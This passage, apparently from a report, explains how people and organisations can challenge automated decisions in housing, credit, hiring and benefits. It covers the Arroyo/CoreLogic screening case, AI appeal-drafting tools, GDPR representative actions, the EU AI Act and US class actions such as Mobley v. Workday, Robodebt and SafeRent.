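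The ruling on who denied the housing differs from the EU Court's approach in SCHUFA. The appeal court accepted that a company can break US housing law without being the landlord, but found CoreLogic's connection to the refusal too indirect. WinnResidential had chosen the search criteria, and the report included an instruction for staff to check that the record applied to Mikhail. But the on-site manager turned him down without seeing the record, and CoreLogic had advertised in 2015 that CrimSAFE delivered an "accept/decline leasing decision" to staff. These facts would matter more in an EU court, which would ask how strongly the landlord had relied on the result. The comparison is imperfect, because SCHUFA concerned the right to information and this part of Arroyo's case concerned discrimination.

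### Keeping out impostors without shutting out helpers

CoreLogic had a good reason to check Arroyo's authority. A tenant-screening file can contain a person's addresses, debts and criminal record, and an abusive former partner could pose as a relative to get the file. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to obtain "proper identification" before they release a file. Federal regulations require them to base the proof they request on the risk of harm from misidentifying someone.

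But checking a representative's authority can also harm the person the check is meant to protect. Mikhail needed his mother to see the file because he couldn't ask for it himself. The Second Circuit accepted that the delay in giving her the file could have injured him, since she could have used it to get the shoplifting charge dismissed sooner.

Requiring a seal was much more reasonable than demanding a power of attorney, but it was still awkward because an impressed seal is a raised mark in the paper that often doesn't show on a photocopy or fax. CoreLogic could have suggested shading the seal with a pencil before copying it, or asked the probate court to confirm the appointment.

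Clear instructions at the start might have prevented much of the delay. A federal regulation already requires certain nationwide agencies to explain what documents to send, and how, when they can't verify someone's identity. Arroyo could not rely on it because her lawyers raised it too late and hadn't shown that CoreLogic was the kind of agency it covers. The trial court also saw no basis for letting individuals sue under the regulation, which would leave a helper unable to enforce it.

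US health law offers two better models. Under federal privacy rules, hospitals and insurers must generally treat someone with legal authority to make a patient's healthcare decisions as if they were the patient. They may refuse if they reasonably believe the representative is abusing the patient or could endanger them. Rules for employer health plans let insurers ask for reasonable proof of a representative's authority, but in urgent cases they must let a health professional who knows the patient's condition act as the representative. In such cases, a delay to check paperwork could do more harm than a mistake about who is asking.

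A decision-maker can also ask for less proof of authority when it is only receiving information. If D's daughter sends the lender a statement for the missing savings account, the lender can check it and correct D's file without telling her anything. It needs that proof only if she wants to see the file or commit D to something. In Arroyo's case, CoreLogic would have had to disclose something, but it could have disclosed only "a pending theft charge in Pennsylvania" instead of the whole file, and that would have been enough for her to act on.

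### AI tools that write appeals

Several services now use AI to help people appeal against health insurers' refusals. Examples in the US include Fight Health Insurance, Counterforce Health and Claimable. Typically, a patient or relative uploads the refusal letter and describes the illness, and the tool drafts an appeal that cites the insurance policy and medical research. Some services also send the appeal to the insurer.

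People clearly need such help. The health research organisation KFF found that people with insurance from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that people appealed against. Many more people might win if appealing took less effort.

It is harder to tell whether AI makes an appeal more likely to succeed. Claimable and Counterforce Health have both reported that most of their users' appeals succeed, but these services may attract people with stronger cases, focus on treatments that insurers often approve on appeal, or hear back mainly from users who won. So even if a tool's users won 70% of the time, the gap between 70% and 44% would not measure the tool's effect. A fair test would randomly give some people an AI draft and others a standard template, then compare how many refusals were reversed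 in each group.

These tools may help most with simple paperwork. One could have flagged that Carmen Arroyo's first form lacked a social security number and that her certificate needed a visible seal, but it could not have proved her authority.

A patient may waste an appeal if the draft cites a nonexistent medical study or gets the diagnosis wrong. Appeals have deadlines, and a plan may allow only one or two before the case goes to an outside reviewer. The person who submits the appeal is usually responsible for checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a document with fictitious cases produced by ChatGPT and then stood by them. A lawyer can be expected to check citations, but a patient may have turned to the tool because they couldn't judge the medical evidence themselves.

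The company behind a tool can be liable too, especially for what it promises. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalised in 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Such an order discourages false advertising, but it doesn't reopen an appeal that a customer lost because of a bad draft.

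Software cannot hold a power of attorney or be a next friend. California's definition of an authorised agent covers people and businesses, so the company that runs an AI tool could qualify, but the tool could not. If an AI tool drafts a letter and D's daughter reads it and sends it herself, she is the representative and the tool is her writing aid. If a company files appeals automatically, it is acting for D and should need permission from D or someone entitled to give it.

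It should also have to tell her before it accepts an offer or drops the case. Privacy is also a concern because the federal health privacy rules bind insurers and most healthcare providers but often don't cover an app that a patient chooses to use. A daughter who had to prove her authority to see her mother's medical records could then upload them to a company with far weaker duties to protect them.

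## Who may legally challenge automated decisions for many people at once?

A fault in one automated system can affect thousands of people, and few of them have a relative who will pursue a challenge as persistently as Carmen Arroyo did. In a representative action, one party or organisation brings a legal claim for many affected people, but winning it doesn't necessarily reverse the decision made about any of them.

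Suppose the hypothetical lender's software ignores money in joint accounts, and three of the refused applicants have one. Amounts are in thousands.

| Applicant | Income | Savings on file | In joint account | Correct score | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 3 | 60 | Approve |
| B | 48 | 3 | 1 | 56 | Refuse |
| C | 40 | 5 | 5 | 60 | Approve |

A court could order the lender to compensate people for past harm, such as the higher interest A paid to borrow elsewhere. It could also order the lender to repair the software, which would help future applicants. Or it could order the lender to rescore the old applications, after which A and C would get their loans and B would not. Only rescoring could provide recourse, though compensation may be worth more to someone who no longer needs the loan.

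### Privacy organisations and the GDPR

Article 80 of the GDPR lets non-profit organisations enforce privacy rights for other people if they have aims in the public interest and are active in data protection. Their powers depend on whether the affected person has given them a mandate (authority to act).

| | With a mandate: Article 80(1) | Without a mandate: Article 80(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Throughout the EU | Only where national law allows it |
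| Complain to a regulator | Yes | Yes |
| Go to court | Yes | Yes |
| Claim compensation | Where national law allows it | No |

Article 80 doesn't mention the right to contest an automated decision. An organisation could sue a lender for denying applicants a human review, but to ask the lender to reconsider D's application, it would probably need D's authority under national law, as any other helper would.

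The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 80(2) broadly in a dispute over Facebook's App Center, which offered free games made by other companies. The App Center told users that playing a game allowed the game to collect their data and post information, such as their scores, in their name. In 2012, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Facebook's Irish company, now called Meta Platforms Ireland, although no user had asked it to. The federation argued that the notice didn't give users enough information for valid consent. The German courts agreed with the federation about the App Center, but the GDPR took effect during the case, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether the federation could still sue.

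In *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2022), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a consumer association can sue over the use of people's data. The association doesn't have to name an affected person, because identifying a category of people may be enough. It also doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm, only claim that the use of data is liable to affect people's rights. It can base its claim on consumer law or unfair competition law as well. The Court reasoned that such a claim can prevent a large number of violations, and so may be more effective than a claim by one person.

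A second ruling, *Meta Platforms Ireland (Action représentative)* (2024), added that the use of data must not be purely hypothetical. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that the Court accepted a failure to inform people as sufficient grounds for a claim. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions, so an association might be able to sue a lender that never told applicants that its decisions were automated.

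In March 2025, the German court ruled for the federation, more than 12 years after the case began. The federation had asked for an order to stop the practice, so the users got no money from the case.

Organisations have made little use of these powers, and *Representation of Data Subjects under the GDPR*, a University of Oslo study, examines why. Organisations can also support people who sue in their own names. In 2023, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, helped by a union and a campaign group, won a ruling from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that entitled them to more information about automated decisions. The court found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals for suspected fraud had been little more than symbolic. This kind of information can help drivers contest a dismissal, but it doesn't reinstate them.

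### Consumer claims and the AI Act

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which member states had to apply from 25 June 2023, goes further than Article 80(2) because it covers compensation. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Consumer protection*, each member state designates organisations or public bodies that can act for groups of consumers to seek injunctions, which order a business to stop a practice, and redress, such as compensation.

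Consumers benefit automatically from an injunction. The European Commission explains that each country can limit redress to people who opt in, extend it to everyone who doesn't opt out, or combine the two. People who live in another country must always opt in. Under *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), consumers covered by a redress order can benefit from it without bringing their own claim, and the organisation can seek redress without having proved the violation in an earlier case.

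The Directive applies only to violations of the EU laws listed in its first annex, which include the GDPR. The Directive permits opt-out claims for compensation, but the GDPR's preamble rules out claiming compensation on behalf of people who have given no mandate.

The Directive protects consumers against businesses, so it would generally cover someone refused a personal loan but not a job applicant or a person challenging a welfare agency. Its open-ended list of redress includes compensation, repair, refunds and ending a contract, but doesn't mention reconsidering an application. The Commission has noted that some countries had not yet put the Directive into national law.

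Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, so a consumer organisation can bring a representative action if a business breaks the Act and harms consumers as a group. But an organisation can't yet sue a lender for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, which don't apply until December 2027.

Under Article 85 of the Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The complainant needs no mandate and doesn't have to be affected, so a charity could report the lender on its own initiative.

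Article 85 is broad about who may complain, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The complainant isn't entitled to a ruling on anyone's application. The GDPR goes further by letting people take a privacy regulator to court if it ignores their complaint.

### Class actions, collective actions and associations

In a US class action, one or a few people sue for everyone in a defined group. A judge must first certify the class, which under the federal rules means checking that:

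1. the group is too large for everyone to join the case individually;
2. its members share a question of law or fact;
3. the claims of the people suing are typical of the group's;
4. those people and their lawyers will protect the group properly.

If the class mainly wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be the best way to handle the dispute. The result then binds every member who hasn't opted out.

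Unlike a class action, a collective action includes only people who opt in. Claims under federal wage laws and age discrimination laws use this form, according to a Mondaq glossary of US terms. Members must be "similarly situated", which is easier to show than the requirements for a class action.

An association can also sue for its members. In *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed this only if at least some members could have sued on their own, the case fit the association's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy required individual members to take part. The last condition usually rules out compensation, since each member would have to prove a loss. An association that sues on its own behalf must instead show that it was itself injured, which the housing centre in the Arroyo case failed to do.

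### When one system treats everyone alike

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women bring a class action over pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions largely at their own discretion, so the women could not point to a common cause. The Court contrasted this with a biased test given to every applicant, which would raise the same question for the whole group. An automated system that scores everyone is much more like that test than like separate decisions by thousands of managers.

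The most important US case to use this argument is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software, including a tool that compares a person's skills with a job posting and can rate the match as strong, good, fair or low. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

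In May 2025, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally allowed a collective action on the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer saw the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

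Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers could switch its AI features off. Lin answered that people who applied to employers that had switched the features off were not in the group. For the rest, the central question was whether the AI put older applicants at a disadvantage, and the answer would be the same for everyone. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants didn't have to show that they would have got the job.

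Lin suggested that a trial could first decide for the whole group whether Workday had broken the law and whether to order it to stop. The court could then consider compensation person by person, taking qualifications into account. This lets the group rely on shared proof while recognizing that members' losses may differ.

Her order only let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants. It did not find discrimination, because at this stage the court asks only whether the claim is plausible. Workday had warned that notices could reach hundreds of millions of people. According to KCCR, a US radio station, applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and just over 15,000 did. Even if only 10 million people were eligible, that would be about 0.15% of them.

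In the latest ruling, in June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law and federal disability law to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the disability claim concerns "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history. Mobley and the other plaintiffs have since asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

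Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, three of which directly challenge the idea that one system treated everyone alike.

- Workday argues that there is no single system. Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses its own settings. This is a serious objection, though the court could respond by dividing applicants according to the feature that scored them.
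- It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. But applicants can't see whether software scored them. Workday had told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with their consent, find individual scores from its skills-matching tool.
- It says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That does weaken the inference from a long run of rejections. It isn't a direct test of age bias, though, which would require comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants with and without the feature.

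Workday also says the data collected for the case contains no ages, so the third question may be hard to answer. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

The law is also uncertain. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over a practice that appears neutral but harms older people more. Those rulings don't bind Lin, and the age claim is still pending.

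If the case fails, public enforcement is unlikely to take its place. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator, supported Mobley in court but had never sued an employer over the use of AI, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025, the president ordered the regulator to stop enforcing claims based on unequal effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

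### What group cases have obtained

Other cases have ended, with very different results. The times below run from the start of each case to the judgment, settlement or final approval.

| Case | Who sued | Money | Change to the system | Decisions reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent (US) | Two renters for a class, with a community agency | $2.275 million, including legal fees | No scores for applicants with housing vouchers for five years, unless independently validated | None | 2½ years |
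| Michigan, federal case | Affected people, a union and a legal charity | None for a class | Limits on automated fraud findings | Tens of thousands after a state review | Nearly 2 years |
| Michigan, state case | Affected people for a class | $20 million | None | None | Over 8 years |
| Robodebt (Australia) | Affected people for a class of over 400,000 | A$112 million, with A$475 million more agreed later | Government had already abandoned the method | Debts cancelled or refunded | 19 months for the first settlement |
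| SyRI (Netherlands) | Rights groups and a union | None | Court struck down the legal basis | None | 2 years |

SafeRent sells scores that landlords use to choose tenants. Mary Louis, one of the two renters, scored 324 when her prospective landlord required 443, and the building's management told her it didn't accept appeals. The lawsuit argued that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and ignored the housing vouchers that would pay much of their rent. The settlement should help later applicants, but it came after Louis had to rent a more expensive flat.

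People harmed by the two public benefit systems got far more recourse. Michigan's software accused people of unemployment fraud without human review, and the penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits. The state later reviewed about 40,000 of these findings and concluded that roughly 85% were wrong. It reversed those findings and refunded about $21 million. The separate class action for damages took much longer, partly because Michigan's Supreme Court had to decide whether people could claim damages under the state constitution.

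Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the ones when they correctly claimed benefits. Deanna Amato brought an individual case with help from a legal aid body, and in November 2019 the government conceded that a debt based on this method was unlawful. Lawyers had started the class action that month. The government announced refunds in May 2020, before the class action settled, so it is hard to say how much each case contributed to the recourse.

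Mass reversals were practical in Michigan and Australia because the fault lay in the method, the government had a record of everyone affected, and it only had to drop a demand for money. A landlord can't give Louis a flat that someone else now lives in, and an employer can't give one job to every applicant whom a biased tool screened out. Where places are limited, the best available recourse may be a new, fair assessment for the next opening.

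SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to find people likely to commit benefit fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. Organisations were well placed to bring this case because individuals often couldn't know that the system had flagged them. But ending the system didn't give those people a review of any investigation that followed.

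### Is it fair to the people who never asked to sue?

A class settlement can take away the claims of people who had no part in negotiating it. The first Robodebt settlement was about A$280 per eligible person before legal costs, and it prevented class members from suing again over the same debts. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later uncovered more evidence about what officials had known. The lawyers went back to court to reopen the settlement, which most class members probably considered final, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

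An opt-in system avoids binding people without their consent. But it leaves out nearly everyone who misses the notice or doesn't understand it, as the numbers in the Workday case suggest. They probably include many of the people who most need a representative, such as the hospital patient who can't deal with letters.

Lawyers who are paid a percentage of the money recovered also earn nothing extra for making the lender rescore A's and C's applications. In the SafeRent settlement, $1.1 million went to legal fees and costs and $1.175 million to the renters' fund. The renters' share looks small partly because these figures leave out the value of the change to the scores. Legal costs were only about 8% of the first Robodebt settlement, so they are not always this high.

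Group claims lose individual detail too. B's file contains the same error as A's, but correcting it gets only A a loan. Paying both the same amount would overcompensate B or undercompensate A. If B's file also misstates their income, a settlement that ends every claim about the refusal could stop B from raising that second error, even though nobody in the group case looked at it.

The main argument for group claims is that most of the individual claims would otherwise never reach a court. Suppose a faulty model costs 5,000 people $300 each, and proving the fault requires an expert who charges $200,000. Nobody would sue alone for $300, but together the claims are worth $1.5 million. If the expert and the lawyers cost $500,000 in total, each person still receives $200.

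Experts cited by Claims Journal say few people sue over AI hiring tools, because many applicants don't know when employers use them and such cases are complex. Workday's critics face these obstacles too.

This reply is convincing for people who would otherwise get nothing. It is much weaker for someone who could afford to sue and who lost a home because of the refusal, so that person needs clear notice and a real chance to opt out. It also doesn't justify settling for money when recourse is possible. If the lender still has the files, a judge asked to approve the settlement should ask why it doesn't require the lender to score them again and send each applicant a letter with the new decision and a way to appeal. The settlement should also release only claims about the joint accounts, so that B remains free to correct the income figure.
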